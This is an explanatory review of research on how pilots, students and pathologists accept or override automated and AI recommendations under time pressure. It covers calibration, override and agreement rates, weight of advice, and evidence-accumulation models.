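# How human operators respond to a high-confidence AI recommendation under time pressure

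## What is being decided, and how deference to AI is measured

Pilots, doctors and security analysts increasingly work with software that recommends what to do next. In many of these jobs, a recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. The operator is the person with authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Often the operator has only seconds or minutes to decide, and the recommendation comes with no indication of uncertainty. Research on how people respond in this situation began in aviation and spread to medicine and other fields. A 1990 flight-simulator experiment produced figures that papers still quote in 2026.

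### The engine-fire study

The experiment took place at NASA's Ames Research Center, where twelve two-person airline crews trained for a day in a simulator and then flew a series of short trips. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) says the original purpose was to compare a paper checklist with two electronic ones. On the "manual" electronic version, pilots touched the screen to acknowledge each item. The "automatic" version sensed about 70% of the items and left the rest to the crew. Four crews used each of the three checklists.

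Before takeoff on the last trip, the crews heard that there were birds near the end of the runway. Just after takeoff, a fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out. Both engines had lost performance. Mosier, in a later chapter on expert decision-making, describes the conflict that followed. The electronic fire checklist for the left engine opened automatically and included shutting that engine down. But the gauges showed the left engine recovering and the right one rapidly getting worse. A crew that followed the whole checklist would have to fly home on the more damaged engine.

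*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), a later analysis of the same flights, reports how many crews shut down an engine: one of the four with the paper checklist, two of the four with the manual electronic version, and three of the four with the automatic version. One of those last three crews restarted the engine immediately.

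These are the 25% and 75% that later papers repeat, often as percentages of pilots. For instance, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) write in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of pilots complied with the faulty recommendation. The percentages are correct, but each one describes four crews. If four of these eight crews were going to shut down an engine regardless of the checklist, chance would put three or more of them in the automatic group about 24% of the time (17 of 70 possible arrangements). Segal notes that Mosier did not run rigorous statistical tests on the difference.

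Other evidence from the same flights is mixed. All twelve crews landed safely. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout gave the automatic-checklist crews the highest overall ratings, including 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision-making, compared with 3.88 for the crews using paper checklists. Segal had doubts about the rating scales, so the ratings aren't enough to dismiss the shutdowns. Mosier also found that crews discussed less information as the checklist became more automated, and that the crews that kept both engines running had discussed more, which is some reason to take the shutdowns seriously. The study is good evidence that trained airline crews can follow a prompt that contradicts gauges they are able to read, but very weak evidence of how often they do.

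### Time, stated confidence and accuracy

Several features of that cockpit are easy to conflate but can vary separately. One is the decision window, the time between when the recommendation appears and the last moment the operator can act on it. The decision window was longer than the nine seconds of the fire warning. The crews could still think, talk and consult their gauges after the light went out, and one crew had time to reverse its decision.

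Another is stated confidence, the certainty that a system expresses about one recommendation, whether as a number, a label or a tone. The checklist gave no probability, only an "ENGINE FIRE" message and a list of steps, which most readers would take as certain. Stated confidence is separate from true accuracy, the share of a system's recommendations that are right. A system that sounds certain may be right nearly always or only half the time, and in either case the operator may have ten seconds or ten minutes. The engine-fire experiment varied the design of the checklist and did not set out to vary any of these, so it can't show whether a longer window or a less certain message would have kept more engines running.

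Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a system labels 200 recommendations "90% sure". It is well calibrated at that level if 180 of them are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 140 are. Calibration is measured over many recommendations, so it gives an operator little assurance about the one on the screen. Even the well-calibrated system is wrong on 20 of the 200, and those carry the same "90% sure" label as the rest. A well-calibrated system is also not necessarily good at the task. If it is right on 60% of the recommendations it labels "60% sure", it is perfectly calibrated at that level but wrong in two cases out of five.

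### Kinds of error

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automated aids into two kinds. An error of commission happens when the operator acts on wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, as in the engine shutdowns. An error of omission happens when the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task with a joystick, a map and four gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge reset. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

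The aid gave no directive on six of 100 events and a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a directive, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. On average, the aided students guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, so they did not make these errors because they thought it was infallible. The actual figure was 94%.

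Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained more on the many events where the aid was right than they lost on the twelve where it failed. Whether the aid would be worth using outside the laboratory depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

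Two further terms describe outcomes. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Under-reliance gets less attention in work on automation, but it is common enough to have its own literature. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount or avoid it even when it outperforms human judgement.

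Automation bias, by contrast, is a claim about how the operator reached the decision. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it in 1998 as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the person follows the machine instead of looking for information. Jovchevski and colleagues split this into a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the operator knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. An observer would see the same engine shutdown in both cases, which is one reason to record what crews say and look at as well as what they do.

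They count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available and the error did not stem from an unreasonable workload. The workload condition matters a good deal when decision windows are short. An operator who has four seconds to approve a recommendation that takes twenty seconds to check may well accept a wrong one. That is overreliance, but calling it bias blames the operator's thinking for an error caused mostly by the schedule.

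### Override rates, and why agreement is not enough

The simplest measure of deference is the agreement rate, which is how often operators go along with the system. Any system that logs approvals can produce this rate, but the rate alone cannot reveal overreliance.

In a hypothetical example, two operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Each decision is yes or no, so overriding a right recommendation produces a mistake.

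| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate on wrong advice | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate on right advice | 0% | 10% |
| Mistaken decisions | 0 | 18 |

Operator A catches every error. Operator B overrides one recommendation in ten whether it is right or wrong, and would do as well by rolling a ten-sided die. Their agreement rates are identical. The reason is a matter of simple algebra. If *p* is the system's accuracy, then

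agreement = *p* × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (acceptance of wrong advice).

This is one equation with two unknowns. When the AI is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and operators agree with it 90% of the time, they could be accepting anywhere from 0% to 100% of its wrong recommendations. A small change in how often they accept the many right recommendations can offset any change in how often they accept the few wrong ones.

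Results from Skitka's students also show that an overall agreement rate can hide how often people follow wrong advice. The aid gave them 94 directives, 88 right and 6 wrong. On average, they responded correctly to 83.03 of the right directives and followed 3.92, or 65%, of the wrong ones. Overall, they agreed with the aid about 92.5% of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 94%. A supervisor who saw only the overall agreement and accuracy rates might conclude that the students had judged the aid almost perfectly.

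So an informative measure needs both the override rate on wrong advice, which should be high, and the override rate on right advice, which should be low. Calculating these rates requires finding out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they planted the errors, but a workplace that only records approvals may never learn it.

### Changes of mind

Researchers can't tell from the two override rates alone whether the AI's advice changed an operator's decision, because an operator who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided. To separate the system's influence from the operator's own error, they need to know what the operator thought before seeing the advice.

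A negative consultation is a correct first judgement that the operator changes to a wrong one after seeing advice. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases alone and gets 80 right. The doctor then sees the system's advice, which is wrong on 10 of those 80, and switches to the wrong answer on 6. Those 6 negative consultations are 6% of all cases, 7.5% of the correct first judgements, and 60% of the cases in which a negative consultation was possible. Papers therefore need to report the denominator with any rate, along with how many initial mistakes the advice corrected. If the advice led the same doctor to correct 15 of the 20 initial mistakes, the final score would be 89 right, up from 80.

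The measure works only in an answer-first arrangement, where the person judges the case before seeing the recommendation. The engine-fire study was advice-first, so pilots saw the warning before they had formed a view. Researchers therefore cannot tell which of the crews that shut down an engine would have done so without the electronic checklist, and can only compare groups.

For estimates on a scale, as opposed to yes-or-no choices, the common measure is the weight of advice:

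weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people move about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average, and that general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI help moved about 54% of the way. A weight of 0.5 is often reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant, though the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are.

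The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Its value is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide real reactions. An alternative divides the size of the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the movement. If the pathologist in the example had dropped from 40% to 30%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, and the alternative would give 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, the same as for a modest step toward the advice.

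Neither version measures whether the advice was good, so a weight of 0.9 could mean that someone used correct advice to fix a first estimate that was far off, or that they relied too much on wrong advice.

### Older baselines from medicine

Two figures from medical reviews are often used as baselines. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues for the first, a negative consultation rate of 6% to 11% in studies across several specialties. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% in their own experiment with pathologists. They credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the second, an estimate that erroneous advice from decision-support software raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The underlying research covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs.

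The two numbers can't be compared directly because the first is a share of consultations and the second is a relative increase. If doctors get 20% of cases wrong without help, a 26% increase brings that to about 25%, not 46%.

Both are also old. The five studies of negative consultations that Rosbach and colleagues name from Goddard's review date from 1999 to 2006, and most involved discrete choices and no medical images. The 6–11% range is also hard to apply to newer systems, because the rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the doctor with 80 correct first judgements uses a better system, which gives wrong advice on only 2 of them, and follows it both times. Negative consultations fall from 6% of cases to 2%, but the share of wrong advice that the doctor follows rises from 60% to 100%.

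## When accepting the recommendation is the better choice

Accepting every recommendation guarantees some overreliance, but it can still be an operator's best policy. That depends mainly on how often the system is right and what the operator can find out before the deadline.

### What a check gains and loses

A simple model of checking needs three numbers. Let *p* be the system's true accuracy at a given stated confidence, for example the share of its "95% sure" recommendations that turn out to be right. Let *d* be the chance that a check in the available time corrects a wrong recommendation, and *f* the chance that it overturns a right one. Without a check, the operator's accuracy is simply *p*. Checking adds the wrong recommendations that the operator corrects and subtracts the right ones that the operator overturns:

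change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*.

Checking therefore improves accuracy only if *d*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the odds that the recommendation is right.

Suppose a hurried check catches half of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.5) and overturns one right recommendation in twenty (*f* = 0.05). Over 1,000 recommendations, the results at two levels of accuracy are:

| True accuracy | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Accuracy after checking | Change |
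|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 92.75% | −2.25 points |
| 80% | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 86% | +6 points |

The break-even accuracy for this operator is about 91%. If the system is more accurate than that and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the operator does better by accepting its recommendations.

Now suppose the screen shows "95%" but recommendations with that label are right only 80% of the time. An operator who takes the label at face value will conclude that a hurried check does more harm than good, and will accept. The reasoning is sound, but the number is false, and deferring costs 6 points of accuracy. Overconfidence of this kind is common in neural networks, as Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*

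The values of *d* and *f* in the table are close to those of Skitka's students in the simplified flying task. The students responded correctly to 47% of the twelve events on which the aid failed, and incorrectly to about 6% of the 88 on which it was right. Always following the aid would have earned a score of 88, and they scored 88.67, so their own checking added less than a point. On the six events for which the aid gave a wrong directive, students without the aid were right 97% of the time, while those with it were right about 35% of the time. So *d* applies to an operator who can see the recommendation, and it can be far lower than the same person's accuracy without it.

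*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports a more demanding experiment, which gives a better picture of *d* and *f* when time is short. In a simulated air traffic control task, 24 people had eight seconds to decide whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 1,200 decisions alone and 1,200 with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Accuracy was 89% without the aid, 94% when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong. People therefore rejected 73% of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.73) and 6% of the right ones (*f* = 0.06). The ratio of *d* to *f*, about 12, was higher than the 9-to-1 odds that the aid was right, so checking improved accuracy. Overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, two points higher than if people had accepted every recommendation.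 If the aid had been right 95% of the time and *d* and *f* had stayed the same, checking would have lowered accuracy by two points compared with accepting everything.

### Unequal costs

Counting correct decisions gives every mistake the same weight. If a wrong acceptance is *c* times as harmful as a wrong override, checking is worthwhile whenever *c* × *d*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

If a wrong acceptance does ten units of harm and a wrong override does one, accepting all 1,000 recommendations from the system that is right 95% of the time does 500 units of harm (50 wrong acceptances at ten each). Checking leaves 25 wrong acceptances and adds 47.5 wrong overrides, for a total of 297.5 units. So checking lowers accuracy but avoids about 40% of the harm. This check reduces total harm as long as a wrong acceptance is more than about twice as harmful as a wrong override. At 80% accuracy,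 however, the same check increases total harm if a wrong override is more than two and a half times as harmful as a wrong acceptance.

In Strickland and colleagues' bonus scheme, a correct decision earned one point, a wrong override lost one, and a wrong acceptance lost nine. Accepting every recommendation would have earned exactly zero. The aid made people more accurate, but on the average accuracies reported, they would have earned about 62 points per 100 trials by using it as they did and about 69 by ignoring it. Participants knew that wrong acceptances carried a substantially larger penalty, but not the exact weights.

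### How readily to override

An operator who becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong recommendations but also overturn more right ones, so *d* and *f* tend to rise together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish between the ability to tell right advice from wrong and a general readiness to accept advice. According to its model, a neutral attitude is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning toward acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

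The operator in the table lost 2.25 points of accuracy by overriding too readily. An operator with the same ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones could demand stronger evidence before overriding. If that lowered *f* from 5% to 1%, *d* would fall from 50% to about 25% under the standard version of signal detection theory, and checking a 95% accurate system would then gain 0.3 points. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never lose accuracy by looking at more of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar ideal as its benchmark, the performance that would result from optimally combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

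Checking a recommendation takes time, however, and a gain of 0.3 points may not justify a delay of several seconds. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) notes that following a correct recommendation can save valuable time in settings such as emergency rooms. If delay does harm, that harm counts against checking, as do the correct recommendations that the operator overturns.

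### The same decision in odds

An operator can use odds to weigh a recommendation against contrary evidence. Suppose two possible answers are equally likely initially. A recommendation that is right 95% of the time favours its answer by 19:1, while the operator's separate evidence, which is right 80% of the time, favours the other answer by 4:1. Dividing 19 by 4 gives odds of 4.75:1 that the recommendation is correct, or a probability of about 83%, so the operator should accept it despite disagreeing.

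If the system's true accuracy is 70%, its recommendation is evidence for its answer at odds of only 2.33:1. The operator's own answer then becomes the better choice, by odds of about 1.7:1.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use the same calculation to describe bias. They raise the odds from the operator's evidence, the AI's output and the prior each to a power, then multiply them. When all the powers are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A power greater than 1 on the AI's odds represents anchoring, an undue pull toward the AI's answer. With a power of 2, the 70% accurate system's odds become 5.4:1 and outweigh the operator's 4:1, so the operator accepts the recommendation.

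Two operators could accept the same bad recommendation for different reasons. One believes a false displayed confidence of 95%, while the other knows the true figure is 70% but gives it too much weight. Correcting the display would help the first operator but do little for the second.

### When accuracy is unknown and errors overlap

Both calculations assume that the operator knows the system's true accuracy. People can use this knowledge when they have it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. Participants then relied on the algorithm selectively.

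In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 online workers learned from 15 examples to predict whether a student would pass a class. The researchers told them that an AI model was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions to create errors that people could catch. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit.

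If that 10% applied equally to right and wrong predictions, *d* across all the AI's errors was about 0.3 at 10 seconds and 0.4 at 25, and *f* was 0.1. That makes *d*/*f* 3 or 4, but if the 85% figure were right, it would have to be at least 5.7 for checking to improve accuracy. At the AI's true accuracy the threshold was only 1.4, so checking raised decision accuracy by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points. The extra time did help, but the size of its effect is uncertain, because the reported confidence interval is compatible with an increase in rejections of 1.5 to 27 points between the shortest and longest limits.

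The odds calculation also assumes that the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. This assumption often fails, because people and machines tend to find the same cases hard or draw on the same information. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which had 479 participants, people working without the AI were right 62% of the time overall, and also 62% of the time where the AI was wrong with low confidence. Where the AI was wrong with high confidence, they were right only 30% of the time, even though they had three pieces of information about each student that the AI lacked.

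Overlapping errors like these make an operator's disagreement less informative. If an operator disagrees with 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, the disagreement is 4:1 evidence that the recommendation is wrong. If the operator disagrees with only 30% of the confident errors and still 20% of right recommendations, the ratio falls to 1.5:1, and the operator should accept the recommendation even if the system is only 70% accurate.

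Rastogi and colleagues used their model to work out how to divide a fixed amount of time among many cases. Their rule gives the least time to high-confidence recommendations and the most to low-confidence ones. They prove that this rule is optimal if extra time never improves accuracy on high-confidence cases and never reduces it on low-confidence ones. The first condition can fail when the system is overconfident, so they advise keeping some minimum time for human oversight.

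Giving people 10 seconds for high-confidence cases and 25 for the others did not raise overall accuracy. All four groups with AI help scored between 61% and 62%, about the same as people working alone. The one benefit was on the AI's low-confidence errors, where people who also saw whether its confidence was "low" or "high" were right 44% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other assisted groups. That was still well below the 62% for people without the AI. Unexpectedly, people with 10 seconds for high-confidence cases and no explanation accepted 84% of those predictions, against about 88% for people who had 17.5 seconds on average. The researchers suspect that giving long limits only to doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

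### How a deadline acts on a decision in progress

The checking model takes *d* and *f* as given. Sequential-sampling models offer an explanation of where they come from and why a deadline changes them. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* traces to Ratcliff's extension of earlier random-walk models.

Applied to a recommendation, the model has an "accept" boundary above and a "reject" boundary below, with a running total of evidence between them. Each new piece of evidence moves the total, on average toward the better-supported answer at a speed called the drift rate, but random noise also pushes it up and down. The person responds when the total reaches a boundary. In the version Chen and Krajbich (2018) use in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, the total after each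 step is the previous total plus the drift plus noise.

In this process, a recommendation can move the starting point toward "accept", so that accepting takes less evidence than rejecting. *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* models cues this way, with a valid cue moving the starting point toward the correct boundary and an invalid one moving it away. People hurrying to meet a deadline settle for less evidence, which the model represents by bringing the boundaries closer together.

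In an example that combines the two effects, the evidence drifts toward the right answer by 0.5 units a second, with noise whose standard deviation is 1 unit over a second. The boundaries are 2 units from the midpoint when there is time and 1 unit under a deadline. From a neutral starting point, decisions take about 3 seconds on average with the wide boundaries and 0.9 seconds with the narrow ones. A recommendation moves the starting point 0.5 units toward "accept".

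| | Wide boundaries | Narrow boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, neutral start | 12% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted, shifted start | 21% | 54% |
| Right advice accepted, neutral start | 88% | 73% |
| Right advice accepted, shifted start | 94% | 90% |

Time pressure pushes an operator's accuracy toward 50% if they start out neutral. If they start out leaning toward acceptance, it makes them accept wrong recommendations more than half the time, because contrary evidence has less opportunity to overcome the lean. But the lean also makes them less likely to reject a correct recommendation in haste. If the system is right 90% of the time, an operator under the deadline is right in about 85% of cases with the lean and 73% without it.

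Chen and Krajbich found this kind of amplification in choices about money. In 200 games, 102 people chose how to divide money with an anonymous partner, sometimes within two seconds and sometimes after a ten-second wait. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. A model in which people start with no bias toward either option predicts the opposite, with time pressure moving both groups closer to choosing each option half the time.

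### Does advice shift the start or the drift?

The recommendation could instead change the drift, by acting as a continuing source of evidence or by weakening the evidence against it. A longer decision window could then make a wrong acceptance more likely. Suppose the contrary evidence adds a drift of 0.5 units a second toward "reject" and the recommendation adds 0.7 toward "accept". With a neutral start, the operator in the example accepts the wrong recommendation 60% of the time with narrow boundaries and 69% with wide ones, which take longer to reach. If the recommendation added only 0.2, the extra time would lower wrong acceptances from 35% to 23%.

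Models fitted to people using automated advice mostly suggest that a recommendation affects the drift, the rate at which evidence builds up. Strickland and colleagues used a related model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately until one total reaches its threshold. The aid's main effect was to slow the build-up of evidence for the answer it had not recommended. They also tested a version in which the recommendation changed the thresholds, which is mathematically equivalent to a head start, and found no support for it. The response times were consistent with these results. Correct overrides took 2.48 seconds, against 2.02 for comparable unaided decisions, but people were no faster when the aid was right, although a head start should have sped up those acceptances. People typically used about two of their eight seconds, so the result may not apply when a deadline forces them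 to stop early.

The effect of advice seems to depend on the quality of the aid. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the stronger aid's advice. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes a general shift toward direct accumulation once an aid is more reliable than the person. This is a sensible response to a better aid, but it also means that advice can move a decision toward the threshold with less evidence from the operator's own observations.

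There is also some evidence for a head start. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people without medical expertise to agree or disagree with advice about bone fractures in X-rays. From two experiments with 46 participants each, they concluded that people began with a preference for agreeing, and that they were slightly more cautious with advice labelled as coming from an AI than with human advice. But the estimates show the preference for agreeing mainly where the advice was wrong. Where it was right, the estimates for agreeing and disagreeing were close in the first experiment, and the preference reversed in the second. People can't know whether advice is right before they examine the X-ray, so a true head start should be the same in both cases. Strickland and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed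 across case types to avoid this kind of circularity.

*A race to belief* (2025) studied a different choice, whether to consult an AI or a person. The fitted starting point was almost neutral, at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 favours neither, but the drift favoured the AI for factual questions and people for social ones.

### Rival explanations, and how to test them

Research on money choices gives reasons to doubt that time pressure makes operators go along with the machine automatically. Dual-process accounts divide thinking into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one, and they hold that a deadline cuts off deliberation and leaves the automatic response, which here would be to accept the recommendation. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, time pressure reduced generous choices from 41% to 37% in the first study, but the effect did not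 appear in either of two replications. That counts against models in which everyone shares the same automatic response. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure weakened people's bias toward immediate payoffs, whereas a dual-process account would predict a stronger bias.

In anchoring accounts, people start from the machine's answer and adjust away from it with effort, stopping once they reach a plausible answer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner. Rastogi and colleagues cite Lieder and colleagues, who treat early stopping as a rational tradeoff between accuracy and time. This fits the checking model, because further adjustment gains little if the advice is usually right. For yes-or-no decisions, anchoring is hard to distinguish from a shifted starting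 point.

Response times can help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the recommendation only shifts the starting point, people should lean toward accepting in their fast responses and much less in their slow ones, whereas if it changes the drift, the lean should persist in slow responses. Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, found the starting-point pattern in a task without advice. Seven observers judged which way a briefly shown pattern tilted, with one tilt more common in some blocks of trials. The bias toward the more common tilt was strong in the faster half of responses (0.63 on their measure) and absent in the slower half (−0.03). Fifty online participants showed the same pattern. Dekel and Sagi argue that a single noisy process can therefore look like a biased fast system and an unbiased slow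 one.

To distinguish a single decision process from two, experiments must also vary the strength of the contrary evidence. A purely automatic response should depend little on that strength, whereas sequential-sampling models predict more and faster overrides when the evidence is strong. Chen and Krajbich found that people decided faster when their preference was stronger, even under the two-second limit, which favours a single process. Estimates on a scale reveal more about anchoring than yes-or-no choices do, because anchored estimates should fall between the advice and the person's own view, and closer to the advice when time is short.

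Rastogi and colleagues found that the share of errors rejected rose from 48% to 67%. This result does not show which explanation is correct, because the same rise is predicted by a shifted start, early stopping, interrupted deliberation, and a change in drift that the contrary evidence can still outweigh.

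## How a deadline changes checking and reliance

When Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would pass a class, those with more time rejected more of the AI's planted errors. This suggests that time pressure makes people defer more to AI, and some researchers treat that as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence "robust" and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance. In the validation study, 20 people had one hour for a coding task and another 20 had four hours. If time pressure increases reliance, a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores.

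In most experiments, people go along with the aid more when time is short. But several show no clear increase in how often people accept the aid's mistakes, and hurried people sometimes do better because they stop second-guessing a system that is usually right.

### Drone targets and the habit of complying

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and how much time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

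The same change in behaviour can raise or lower the operator's accuracy, depending on how often the aid is right. Suppose a deadline raises acceptance of right recommendations from 85% to 95%, and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 70%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the first change adds 9.5 percentage points to the operator's accuracy and the second subtracts 1.5, for a net gain of 8 points. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the same changes add 6 points and subtract 12, for a net loss of 6. The two effects cancel out when the aid is right 75% of the time, which is also the break-even point in the checking inequality.

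*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises related work by Rice and Keller (2009). People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with the aid, and they matched or beat its performance. Those who beat it must have caught some of its errors, so they were not accepting every recommendation.

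Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, probably because people who can find a target at a glance are already accurate in a hurry and have little to gain from following the recommendation.

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) tested whether people who learn to comply with an aid under time pressure keep complying once the pressure is gone. Seventy-two students at New Mexico State University completed two sessions with an aid that was 95% reliable. Some were hurried in both sessions, some in neither, and the rest in only the first or only the second. Students who had been hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were still under pressure. They had found that complying worked well, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule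 the aid.

The students kept complying after they had more time, which suggests that they had learned something about the aid. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) gives a version of the dual-process account, in which demanding conditions push people to rely on intuition. If that alone explained the students' compliance, they should have complied less once they had more time.

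Learning to check less was reasonable with an aid that was right 95% of the time. But operators who learned the job under time pressure may not go back to checking when they are given more time to decide. That could be a problem if the system later became less accurate, for example because it started to receive a different kind of image.

### Searching less

Compliance rates don't show how much people checked before they complied. Rieger and Manzey measured checking more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, published online in 2022. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable decision aid. The researchers used a mouse-over method to track how much of the image people inspected. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other.

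Time pressure made people worse at telling images that contained a target from images that didn't, but only when they worked without the aid. People searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. However, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone at every level of time pressure. So people were still overruling the aid too often, or on too little evidence, even though they had done less of the searching that could justify an override. Rice and Keller's hurried participants, by contrast, at least matched their aid.

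Later papers cite Rieger and Manzey for opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues write that some research has found reduced reliance on automation in time-critical situations. They cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), rather than the medical study. The abstract of the luggage-screening study reports that time pressure harmed performance in some conditions, but it doesn't mention a fall in reliance, and performance can get worse while reliance stays the same or rises.

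Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, interpret the medical study the opposite way, as a sign of increased reliance. Their interpretation fits the results better, but a drop in search isn't enough to establish it, because people with less time search less with or without an aid. Showing that pressure raised reliance would require evidence that, when time was short, the aid affected search more or people agreed with it more often. The medical study therefore shows that hurried people check less, but it doesn't support the claim that they rely less on the aid.

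### Ten seconds for a tissue sample

Most of this research uses students or online volunteers, but Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology. Of these, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI model's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

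The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not stage its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this uneven accuracy to differences between the datasets the images came from.

Overall, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0 with the AI. When they worked alone, their error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, compared with 11.7 and 12.2 when they had the AI. The AI may have prevented most of the extra error from hurrying, but the difference between the two increases was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.46).

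Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI rose under time pressure. The average weight of advice, in the version that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Harmful changes of mind did not become more common under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. By that standard, the experts made 38 negative consultations in 560 assisted estimates (the 7% rate mentioned earlier), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The equal counts are limited evidence that time pressure had no effect, because with numbers this small the true rate under pressure could easily be about four percentage points higher or lower.

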